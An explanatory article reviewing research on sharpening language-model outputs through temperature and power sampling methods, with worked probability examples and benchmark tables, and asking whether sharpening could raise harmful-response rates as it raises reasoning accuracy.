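# Does sharpening a language model's output distribution amplify harmful content as well as good reasoning?

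## The claim that sharpening amplifies whatever a model contains

A large language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and a chatbot replies by drawing from those probabilities one word or word-piece at a time. Sharpening is any change that gives more probability to the responses a model was already likely to produce and less to the others. Developers can sharpen a model by changing how they draw responses from it or by training it further on its own most likely answers. Most research on sharpening concerns mathematics, programming and science questions. Sharpening often raises the share of correct answers to these questions without any outside judge of which answers are correct.

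*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster way to sharpen a model at the moment of use. The method boosts what is already probable without a reward model (a second program that scores responses) or human feedback, so its safety depends entirely on the underlying model. Ji and colleagues write in their impact statement that if that model contains hazardous knowledge or biases, the method could theoretically sharpen them "just as effectively as it sharpens mathematical reasoning".

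This is a caution they did not test. Their experiments cover 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). On the mathematics problems, their sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 49.8% to 70.8%. None of the three benchmarks measures harmful output.

Other researchers who work on sampling have judged the risk smaller. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) expect no significant harm directly from their method and mention only the general worry that cheaper development also helps people with bad aims. Their ethics statement is weak evidence that they weighed this question, because it describes the work as a contribution to data-efficient training, which is not really the paper's subject. *A Model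 of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different way of drawing responses from published models, treats the method as carrying no misuse risk beyond that of the models themselves. Ji and colleagues also place the danger in the underlying model, but they disagree with that paper about whether a change in sampling can make a given model more dangerous.

### How a model gives a response its probability

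Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt $z$ and a response $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

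The final token marks the end of the response. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the end marker is drawn. Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this is equivalent to drawing the whole response from $p(x \mid z)$.

A kind of response can be far more probable than any single response of that kind. In an invented example, a user asks a model how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. The model gives probability 0.6 to opening with "Sorry" and then, if we treat the rest of the sentence as one step, probability 0.5 to "I can't help with that." This exact reply has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The model also gives probability 0.3 to opening with "First", but instructions can continue in thousands of ways. After a hundred tokens, any particular set of instructions has a tiny probability,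 even though all of them together still have a total probability of 0.3.

A refusal has a probability like any other response. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, estimates this probability by adding up the probabilities of 22 typical refusal openings for each request. Across five models, the total ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. The remainder covers compliant answers and refusals that open in some other way. Further training on harmful material reduced the same models' totals to between 0.03 and 0.07.

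### Pretrained models, post-training and the loose word "base"

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token. They expose it to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Web pages usually make up a large part of this material, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that common pretraining datasets contain harmful, toxic, abusive and even illegal content.

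A model that has only been pretrained produces plausible text, which need not be correct or decent. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. Given a multiple-choice question laid out in the same way, a pretrained model may continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong, which is a successful prediction of text. Chan and colleagues found such passages in a pretraining corpus, including a demonstration of a common error in supply-and-demand analysis. They discuss reasoning, but the same point applies to harmful content. If abusive replies commonly follow a certain kind of message on the web, an abusive reply is a good prediction.

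Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers show the model pairs of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning), teach it to favour the responses people prefer, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The instruction-tuning recipe in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also includes some safety training and examples of refusals. Chatbots learn to refuse requests largely during post-training.

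The *International AI Safety Report* and Chan and colleagues both use "base model" for the product of pretraining alone. Papers on sharpening use the term more loosely. Karan and Du's three "base models" include Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is instruction-tuned. Ji and colleagues' four include DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been through reinforcement learning. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) applies the term to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The impact statement's advice to sharpen only base models that have undergone safety filtering or instruction tuning makes sense only if "base" means whatever model one starts from. "Starting model" is a clearer term for that, and "pretrained model" is clearer for a model that has had no post-training.

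The distinction between pretrained and instruction-tuned models matters because the same sharpening can affect them very differently. Talwar and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen2.5-7B towards sharpened forms of their own distributions, using the same sharpening setting. The instruction-tuned version scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 73.1% with ordinary sampling. The pretrained version collapsed into overly short responses, and they could not report a score for it. The difference between the two kinds of model is presumably larger on harmful requests, since safety training targets those requests.

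Pretrained models may also have been trained on the kind of text used in post-training. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the data for this phase often include text formatted as instructions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot rule out that recent pretrained models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on the output of other language models. That output may well include polite refusals, so a model can learn a little post-training behaviour without any post-training.

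### Three readings of the claim

The claim that sharpening amplifies whatever a model contains is easy to infer from the impact statement, but it is false if taken literally. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one before and after sharpening, so some responses can become more likely only if others become less likely. Karan and Du define sharpening as giving more weight to the likely regions of a distribution and less to the unlikely ones.

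Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One standard form of sharpening changes these to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the harmful response is the most likely one, it becomes more common, but if it is the least likely, it falls to about a fifth of its former frequency. Sharpening can therefore make a response rarer even though the model contains it, in the sense of sometimes producing it.

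A more careful version of the claim is that sharpening amplifies whatever is most probable, good or bad. This is close to true by definition, and experiments on reasoning show that sharpening can amplify wrong answers. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied a common technique in which a model solves the same problem several times and the most frequent final answer is chosen. When they replaced ordinary samples with sharpened ones, scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points. In the setting they examined most closely, correct solutions gained probability overall, but the strongest wrong answer gained more.

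Their explanation is that sharpening acts on each written-out solution separately. Three correct solutions of moderate probability can together outweigh one wrong solution that is more probable than any of them. Sharpening favours the most probable single solution, so the vote can flip to the wrong answer. The collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw is similar. The probability of a short response is a product of fewer probabilities, so it tends to be higher. Sharpening therefore favoured short responses even though they were not good.

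The effect of sharpening on safety depends on whether the starting model's most probable response to a given prompt is harmful, and this version of the claim leaves that open. The response could be instructions for getting into the shed or "Sorry, I can't help with that."

The impact statement goes further than this, because "just as effectively" amounts to a claim that harm grows as strongly as reasoning improves. Reasoning improves because, as Karan and Du found, solutions with higher probability under the starting model tend to be correct more often. For harm to grow to the same extent, higher-probability responses would need a similar tendency to be harmful on the prompts where harm matters. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, and the size of the effect depends on how probability is spread across the two kinds of response.

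Sharpening also does not improve reasoning by a fixed amount that an increase in harm could match. In Ji and colleagues' results, it improved Qwen2.5-7B by 21 percentage points on MATH500 but by 7 on GPQA, and it improved DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which reinforcement learning had arguably sharpened already, by one point on MATH500. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* reports that sharpening during sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on harder competition problems. Yang and colleagues add that the same sharpening setting can barely change the distribution on one problem and nearly collapse it on the next, depending on how widely the probabilities of the solutions differ. If the effect varies this much within mathematics, it would be something of a coincidence for sharpening to amplify harmful content and mathematical reasoning equally. Equal effects remain possible for some models and prompts,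 but only measurement can show which ones.

### Three things called harmful content

"Harmful content" also covers several things that can change independently. One is the probability that a model complies with a harmful request. For example, someone asks for a text message that will trick an elderly relative into handing over her bank password, and the model writes it. Any fluent writer could do this without special knowledge. The response is harmful because the model wrote the message instead of refusing.

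Hazardous knowledge is different, because a model can have it without being inclined to help people misuse it. For example, a model may know which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and still decline to tell a person who has announced a wish to hurt someone. The same information belongs on a warning label. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly distinguishes a system's harmful capabilities from its harmful propensities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an argument that safety training often suppresses what a model can do without removing it. On that view, a model that reliably refuses may still have all the knowledge it had before the training.

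Finally, a model can produce toxic or biased text even when there is no harmful request to refuse and no secret to reveal. For example, a user might ask for the next paragraph of a story about a family that has just moved into the street, and the continuation might insult the family for their nationality.

Researchers therefore test instruction-tuned and pretrained models differently. Safety researchers often report a harmful-response rate (many papers call it attack success rate), the share of test prompts that draw a response which a judge marks as harmful. For instruction-tuned models, this rate mainly measures willingness to comply with harmful requests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tests such models on four standard collections of harmful requests, but gives its pretrained models the beginning of a harmful prompt and checks whether they complete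 it. The warning from Chan and colleagues applies here too, because a pretrained model that continues a harmful text is predicting the text and not necessarily obeying a request.

The comparison with mathematics fits hazardous knowledge best, because accurate dangerous instructions are a kind of correct answer. It fits willingness to comply much less well, because a safety-trained model may already be much more likely to refuse than to comply before any sharpening. For toxic text, the effect of sharpening depends a good deal on what people usually write after the words in the prompt. Ji and colleagues mention hazardous knowledge and biases but not willingness to comply, although that is what the standard collections of harmful requests mostly measure and what refusal training is meant to change.

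## How sharpening works: temperature and power sampling

Developers can sharpen a model as it generates text in two main ways. They can lower the temperature, a setting that reshapes the probabilities of each next token, or they can try to reshape the probabilities of whole responses. The two methods look similar mathematically but can shift the same model's outputs in opposite directions. A claim about how sharpening affects harmful content therefore has to specify the method.

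### Temperature and the power distribution

Temperature, written $\tau$, acts on one token at a time. It raises the probability of every possible next token to the power $1/\tau$ and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities again sum to one:

$$p_\tau(x_t \mid z, x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid z, x_{<t})^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid z, x_{<t})^{1/\tau}}.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text written so far and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1/2 the exponent is 2, so if two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher temperature flattens the probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

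The power distribution applies the exponent to the whole response instead, and divides only once:

$$\pi_\alpha(x \mid z) = \frac{p(x \mid z)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid z)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The sum in the denominator covers every possible response to the prompt. If one response is twice as probable as another under the starting model, it becomes four times as probable with α = 2 and sixteen times as probable with α = 4, the usual setting in experiments on reasoning. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the mode, the most probable response.

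Sampling at temperature 1/α uses the same exponent as the power distribution, but Karan and Du call it a common misconception that this makes the two equivalent. An invented example shows the difference. A response can start with opening *a* or opening *b*. Opening *a* has only one possible continuation, and the resulting response has probability 0.40. Opening *b* has three, and each resulting response has probability 0.20.

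| | Starting model | Power distribution, α = 2 | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one response with opening *a* | 40% | 57% | 31% |
| Each response with opening *b* | 20% | 14% | 23% |
| All responses with opening *b* | 60% | 43% | 69% |

The power distribution squares each response separately. Opening *a* gets a weight of 0.40² = 0.16, and opening *b* gets 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so *a* ends up with 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%. Temperature squares the total probability of each opening, because at the first step the model has not yet chosen a continuation. Opening *b* then gets 0.60² = 0.36 against 0.16 for *a*, which leaves *a* with 31%. In general, if an opening leads to responses with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its weight under the power distribution is a sum of powers, and its weight under temperature is a power of the sum:

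$$p_1^\alpha + \dots + p_n^\alpha \qquad \text{against} \qquad (p_1 + \dots + p_n)^\alpha.$$

Lowering the temperature therefore favors openings with high total probability, no matter how many continuations share it, while the power distribution favors openings that lead to a few very probable responses. A lower temperature always sharpens the choice of the next token, but not always the distribution over whole responses; in the example, it made the most probable response rarer.

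With α = 4 the gap grows, and opening *a* gets 84% under the power distribution and 16% under temperature 1/4. The gap can become almost total. Suppose *a* has probability 0.10 and a single continuation, while *b* has probability 0.90 divided equally among 10,000 continuations. With α = 2, *a* is chosen about 99% of the time under the power distribution and about 1% of the time under temperature 1/2. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token responses.

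### Revising a draft with Metropolis–Hastings

Lowering the temperature takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes every next-token probability. Drawing from the power distribution is much harder because of the sum over all responses. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^T$ responses of length $T$, far too many to add up. Power sampling is any method for drawing, exactly or approximately, from the power distribution without computing this sum.

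Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. The troublesome sum is the same for both, so it cancels. Their sampler first writes a draft and then makes repeated attempts to revise it. In each attempt it:

1. picks a random position in the draft and keeps everything before it;
2. writes a new ending from that position, using the starting model at temperature 1/α;
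3. compares the new version $x'$ with the old version $x$, and keeps the new one with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x' \mid z)^\alpha}{p(x \mid z)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right\}.$$

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current draft is $x$. The ratio of powers favours the more probable response, and the ratio of proposal probabilities corrects for low-temperature drafting producing some responses more readily than others.

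In the example above, suppose the current draft has opening *b*, and the sampler rewrites it from the start and gets the response with opening *a*. The ratio of powers is 0.16 / 0.04 = 4. Drafting at temperature 1/2 produces the *a* response 31% of the time and any given *b* response 23% of the time, so the correction is 0.75. The product is 3, so the sampler always accepts the rewrite. The reverse move has a product of 1/3, so the sampler accepts it a third of the time. After many such moves, the draft has opening *a* 57% of the time, as the power distribution requires.

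Responses are long, so Karan and Du build them in blocks of 192 tokens. The sampler drafts a block, makes ten attempts to revise everything written so far, and then drafts the next block. As the response grows, each attempt generates more tokens on average because a random cut leaves more text to rewrite. They estimate that the sampler generates about $NT^2/4B$ tokens for a response of $T$ tokens, with $N$ attempts per block of $B$ tokens. Their responses to MATH500 problems averaged 679 tokens, so by this estimate the sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

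Waiting time increases more, because each attempt must finish before the next can start. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured waits 10 to 43 times as long as those of ordinary sampling across four models and four benchmarks. They also calculate that ten attempts per block would require at least six times as much computation as ordinary sampling, even if every attempt changed only the newest block.

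With enough attempts, Metropolis–Hastings will reach the power distribution, but Karan and Du warn that the number needed can grow exponentially. Zhou and colleagues explain why the sampler may be slow in practice. A long solution usually depends on a few early choices, such as whether to attempt a proof by induction or by contradiction, and most of the later tokens follow from those choices. If the important choice comes at token 20 of a 600-token solution, a random cut falls early enough to change it only about one time in thirty. The other attempts mostly rewrite details. Zhou and colleagues instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, which they take as a sign of a real choice. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of attempts needed then depends on the number of choices in the solution, whereas with random cuts it can grow with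 the solution's length in tokens.

### Correcting each token with trial continuations

Ji and colleagues avoid revision altogether. They prove that a sampler can draw from the power distribution one token at a time if it multiplies each token's low-temperature weight by a correction factor $\zeta_t$:

$$\pi_\alpha(x_t \mid z, x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid z, x_{<t})^\alpha \, \zeta_t(x_t), \qquad \zeta_t(x_t) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \mid z, x_{\le t})^\alpha.$$

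The sum runs over every way of continuing the response after token $x_t$. It is close to 1 if one continuation is almost certain, and small if the probability is spread over many continuations. In the example, opening *a* has a single certain continuation, so its factor is 1. Opening *b* has three continuations with probability 1/3 each, so its factor is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. Multiplying the low-temperature weights 0.16 and 0.36 by these factors gives the power distribution's weights, 0.16 and 0.12. At the last token there is nothing left to continue, so the factor is 1 and the two methods give the same probabilities.

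For real text this sum is also far too long to compute, but a sampler can estimate it. The factor equals the average of $p(x_{>t} \mid z, x_{\le t})^{\alpha-1}$ over continuations sampled from the starting model. Ji and colleagues take the eight most likely next tokens, generate eight trial continuations ("rollouts") after each, and average the results for each token. They then choose among the eight tokens using the corrected weights. They can shorten the rollouts to save time. In their experiments, they apply the look-ahead to blocks of text.

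A ratio of estimates from so few rollouts is systematically off. Ji and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, which repeats the estimate with each rollout left out in turn and uses the differences to cancel most of the bias. With $M$ rollouts, the bias then shrinks in proportion to $1/M^2$ instead of $1/M$. Without this correction, scores fell by 4.29% on average. Restricting the choice to eight tokens and shortening the rollouts add further bias that the jackknife does not remove. The guarantees are also of little use for estimating the bias with eight rollouts. In the worst case Ji and colleagues analyse, the constant in front of $1/M^2$ grows exponentially with the number of tokens left to generate, although they consider this case unrealistic for trained models.

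The method is much faster than Metropolis–Hastings. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings. In the test with the smallest gap, it took 0.25 minutes, compared with 0.63. Azizi and colleagues report that it uses 2.5 to 3.5 times the resources of ordinary sampling overall.

### Keeping a population of partial responses

Power-SMC, the sampler that Azizi and colleagues propose, needs neither revisions nor trial continuations. SMC stands for sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that follow many candidates at once and give each of them a weight. Power-SMC writes 64 candidate responses side by side. At each step it adds one token to every candidate at temperature 1/α, and multiplies that candidate's weight by

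$$\sum_v p(v \mid z, x_{<t})^\alpha.$$

This sum is near 1 when the model is almost certain of the next token and near 0 when many tokens are plausible. Candidates therefore lose weight wherever the model is uncertain about the next token. Azizi and colleagues prove that no rule that ignores future tokens can keep the weights more stable than sampling at temperature 1/α.

In the two-opening example, sampling 52 candidates at temperature 1/2 gives an average of 16 that start with *a* and 36 that start with *b*, all with the same weight after the first token. The next token is certain for the *a* candidates, so they keep their weight, while the weight of each *b* candidate falls to a third of what it was. The total weights are then in the ratio 16 to 12, so drawing a candidate in proportion to its weight gives *a* 57% of the time.

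In a long response, a few candidates can end up with nearly all the weight. Power-SMC therefore checks every 64 tokens how evenly the weight is spread, using the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights after they are scaled to sum to one. With 64 candidates, it is 64 if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single candidate has all the weight. If it falls below 32, the sampler copies heavy candidates, drops light ones and resets the weights. At the end, it draws one response with probability proportional to its weight. Azizi and colleagues also raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that early differences do not determine the outcome.

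Power-SMC computes 64 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but a graphics processor can handle them in parallel. It took 0.76 to 3.14 times as long as ordinary sampling, and can be faster if the sharpened responses end sooner. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, peak memory use rose from 15.45 to 18.38 gigabytes.

### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

All three samplers would match the power distribution if they had unlimited computation. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues concluded that none of them matches it at practical compute budgets. In their account, each sampler keeps the most probable candidates it finds and discards the rest, so it becomes a search for high-likelihood responses and the value of α has little influence on the result.

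Their evidence is strongest for Power-SMC. With 64 candidates and α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and it fell again after each reset. By the end of the run they traced, all the candidates descended from six distinct beginnings, so the final draw was from a few nearly identical texts. On one MATH500 problem, Power-SMC's responses had almost the same log-likelihood whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4. The likelihoods should have risen with α, as they did for a model that Talwar and colleagues had trained towards the power distribution.

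Azizi and colleagues reported some of this collapse themselves. Without the gradual increase in α, their effective sample size averaged 14.5 out of 64 at the first check. The gradual increase raised it to 27.5, but α had reached only about 2.9 at that point. Each round of copying still left an average of about 14 distinct ancestors, and the losses compound over a long response.

For Metropolis–Hastings, Talwar and colleagues ran 400 steps and compared the sampler with a simple hill-climber that omits the correction for how responses are proposed. As α grew, the ratio of powers outweighed the correction, and the sampler behaved more and more like the hill-climber, moving only when it found a more probable response. This evidence is less conclusive because a sampler that had correctly reached a very concentrated distribution would also reject most moves.

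The response lengths, however, give some support to Talwar and colleagues' conclusion. They saw responses become very short when they trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, and they argue that the samplers avoid this collapse only by failing to converge. Karan and Du's responses from the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B were longer than ordinary ones, at 679 tokens compared with 600. If short responses dominate that model's power distribution too, then the sampler was still some distance from its target. This evidence is only suggestive, because the collapse could have causes specific to training.

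The case against trial continuations is that a single rollout can determine the whole average. The log-probabilities of rollouts hundreds of tokens long can differ by hundreds. A difference of just 10 makes one rollout about 22,000 times as probable as another, and with α = 4 the estimate cubes this ratio, to roughly ten trillion. The sampler then in effect picks the option with the most probable single rollout. The argument seems right about long rollouts, but it does not fit well with Ji and colleagues' finding that accuracy depended on α, with values of 4 or 5 doing better than 8. Karan and Du, by contrast, saw little change in accuracy once α reached 2. They took this as a sign that their method is robust, but a search that hardly responds to α would be expected to give the same result.

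Talwar and colleagues also built a deliberately crude method to compare with Power-SMC. It writes 16 low-temperature responses in parallel, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four with the highest probability and copies them. It came within one percentage point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for all three models they tested, and was 1.5 to 3.2 points behind on GPQA's science questions. Simply selecting high-probability responses therefore accounts for much of what Power-SMC achieves, but perhaps not all of it. Azizi and colleagues found that Power-SMC and Metropolis–Hastings solved nearly the same share of problems when they took several samples per problem. They take this as confirmation that both methods draw from the same distribution, but two methods that only searched for high-likelihood responses would probably have similar scores too.

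### Predicting harmful output from the formula

Given the probabilities under the starting model, we can easily use the power formula to calculate how the share of harmful responses should change. The result is exact for the power distribution but may be wrong for the text a sampler returns. Temperature sampling doesn't have this problem, because a decoder applies the temperature formula exactly at every token.

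α is therefore not a reliable measure of how much sharpening has taken place. If a safety test found the same rate of harmful responses at α = 2 and α = 4, the sampler might have behaved almost identically at both settings, so we would learn little about the power distribution itself.

The samplers may also follow the power formula least closely in a response's opening words, which usually determine whether it is a refusal. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler seldom revises the opening of a long response. At Karan and Du's settings, a 768-token response goes through 40 attempted revisions, but on average only about one revision for every three responses starts within the first three tokens. In most runs, the opening therefore comes from the low-temperature draft, so the balance between refusing and complying could end up closer to the temperature formula than to the power formula. A test by Ji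 and colleagues on a toy problem supports this. With few steps, Metropolis–Hastings tended to favor the same outputs as its low-temperature drafts.

A search also cannot select a response that it never draws. If low-temperature sampling produces a response once in a thousand attempts, 64 independent draws would miss it about 94% of the time, however much weight the power formula gives it. The formula better predicts the search's output when the sampler often draws the response with the most weight, which can be a stock refusal in a safety-trained model.

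These doubts come from tests on mathematics and science problems, where solutions often run to hundreds of tokens. In a one-sentence refusal, the weights have far fewer tokens over which to diverge, so the samplers may come closer to the power distribution when all the likely responses are short. None of these groups ran its sampler on harmful requests. For now, the formula is a more reliable guide to which responses sharpening favours than to how strongly it favours them. Both the power distribution and a likelihood search favour the more probable of two complete responses that a sampler has drawn.

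## Why sharpening improves reasoning, and whether hazardous knowledge follows

Sharpening gives a model no new information, so any improvement has to come from something the model already contains. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation, based on the observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A language model can easily compute the probability of a finished response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. A model may therefore give a good solution a higher probability than the alternatives and still seldom write it.

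### Log-probability as a reward

Huang and colleagues describe sharpening as the pursuit of a "self-reward", a score that comes from the model and not from an outside judge. The simplest choice is the log-probability of the whole response:

$$r_{\text{self}}(x \mid z) = \log p(x \mid z).$$

A fully sharpened model always returns the mode, its most probable response, which has the highest reward. This helps with a task only if better responses to a question tend to be more probable. Huang and colleagues treat this condition as an assumption to be tested, and their theorems do not prove it.

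The theorems concern the cost of reaching the mode. That cost depends on a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the mode's probability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{p(x^\star(z) \mid z)}\right],$$

where $x^\star(z)$ is the mode for prompt $z$. If the mode has probability 1/20 on every prompt, the coefficient is 20. Suppose a training method can only draw responses and look up their probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of draws it needs grows in proportion to this coefficient, apart from logarithmic factors. Training a model on the most probable of many draws comes close to that limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage for some classes of model.

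The proofs don't require the mode to be a good answer, so they apply equally whether it is a correct proof, a common mistake, a set of dangerous instructions or a refusal. Short stock refusals turn up within a few draws, so they meet the coverage requirement more easily than any particular long set of instructions. Huang and colleagues also analyse a looser goal that accepts responses nearly as probable as the mode and needs much less coverage.

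A toy problem from Ji and colleagues shows how a model's most probable response can also be correct. Asked to work out 2 + 2, the model starts with a plan 40% of the time and with a guess 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer with probability 0.95 and guessing with probability 0.55, so the model is right 71% of the time. Planning and then answering correctly is the most probable complete response, with probability 0.38, because the guesses are split between a right answer (0.33) and a wrong one (0.27). The power distribution with α = 4 raises the share of right answers to 86%. Sampling at temperature 1/4 raises it only to 74%, because it strengthens the initial preference for guessing.

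The improvement here depends on the sound method nearly always producing the same answer. If the response with probability 0.38 had been a common mistake, sharpening would have raised its probability to 0.55.

### Testing whether probability tracks correctness

To test their assumption, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest log-probability, a method called best-of-N. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on school and competition mathematics, logic problems, and college-level biology, physics and chemistry. Best-of-50 beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding for only some combinations, including at least one task for every model and at least one model for every task.

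They also found that correct responses had higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination they examined. This is limited evidence because each comparison pools responses to many questions. Easy questions tend to get answers that are both probable and correct, so the pattern could appear even if probability did not separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Best-of-50 avoids this problem because it chooses among responses to the same question.

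Drawing more responses sometimes lowered accuracy, for two reasons. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, did the task too poorly for their log-probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on school mathematics, the most probable responses were short and left out the working. Two other self-rewards, the average log-probability per token and agreement with the most common final answer, generally gave larger improvements. The probability of the whole response, which the power distribution sharpens, is therefore a useful signal of quality but probably not the best one.

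### Power sampling on reasoning benchmarks

Karan and Du compared power sampling with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, a model attempts each training problem several times, and the attempts that score above the group's average are reinforced. Their GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved with a single response. Both Qwen models are pretrained models, unlike Phi-3.5-mini-instruct.

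| Starting model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling, α = 4 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
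| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling improved every score, and on the two Qwen models it came within about four points of GRPO on mathematics. Lowering the temperature alone produced much of that improvement, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, power sampling beat GRPO by almost 60 points on HumanEval, but this partly reflects GRPO's poor results on that model, where it barely improved mathematics and made programming worse than before training.

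The starting scores are also uncertain. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, almost twice Karan and Du's figure. From that baseline, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler adds 12 points instead of 29. Matching numbers in different papers are not always independent confirmation, because later papers do not always repeat the measurements. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which proposes a sampler guided by the model's uncertainty, takes the scores of all the methods it compares against from earlier papers.

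The finding that sharpening improves reasoning has held up better than estimates of how much it helps. Ji and colleagues' sampler raised the larger Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH500 from 57.7% to 74.8%. Lowering the temperature improves reasoning less dependably. Setting it to 1/4 reduced the MATH500 score of the GRPO-trained DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL from 49.2% to 41.2%.

Talwar and colleagues find clear gains only where the starting model already suits the task. Training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B towards the power distribution raised its GPQA score from 35.9% to 41.0% and gave it the best results of any method they tried on both GPQA and MATH500. The same training raised the weaker Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's MATH500 score from 38.9% to 43.6%, a smaller gain than the Power-SMC sampler produced, and barely changed its GPQA score (29.1% to 29.2%). Two models are too few to establish a general rule,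 but the result fits what Huang and colleagues saw with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Talwar and colleagues also provide evidence that total log-probability can be a poor guide to correctness. They generated several responses at temperature 1/4 from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing the response with the highest total log-probability gave 62.6% on MATH500, slightly worse than the 63.1% from a single low-temperature response. Choosing by average log-probability per token gave 67.2%. Length probably explains much of the difference, because the total favours short responses, unlike the average.

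### Where likelihood stops helping

The limits of the self-reward are clearer on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied Karan and Du's power sampling to pretrained models and compared the results with those from the same models after reinforcement learning with GRPO. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models, which was 18% to 27% of the 13-point gain from reinforcement learning on each. The improvement was small partly because the ordinary sampling used as a baseline had a temperature of 0.6 and left out the least likely tokens, so it was already somewhat sharpened.

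They also counted how many of the 500 problems Qwen3-4B-Base solved at least once in eight attempts. The model solved 400 with power sampling and 408 with standard sampling. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with standard sampling. Sharpening made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not extend the range of problems it solved.

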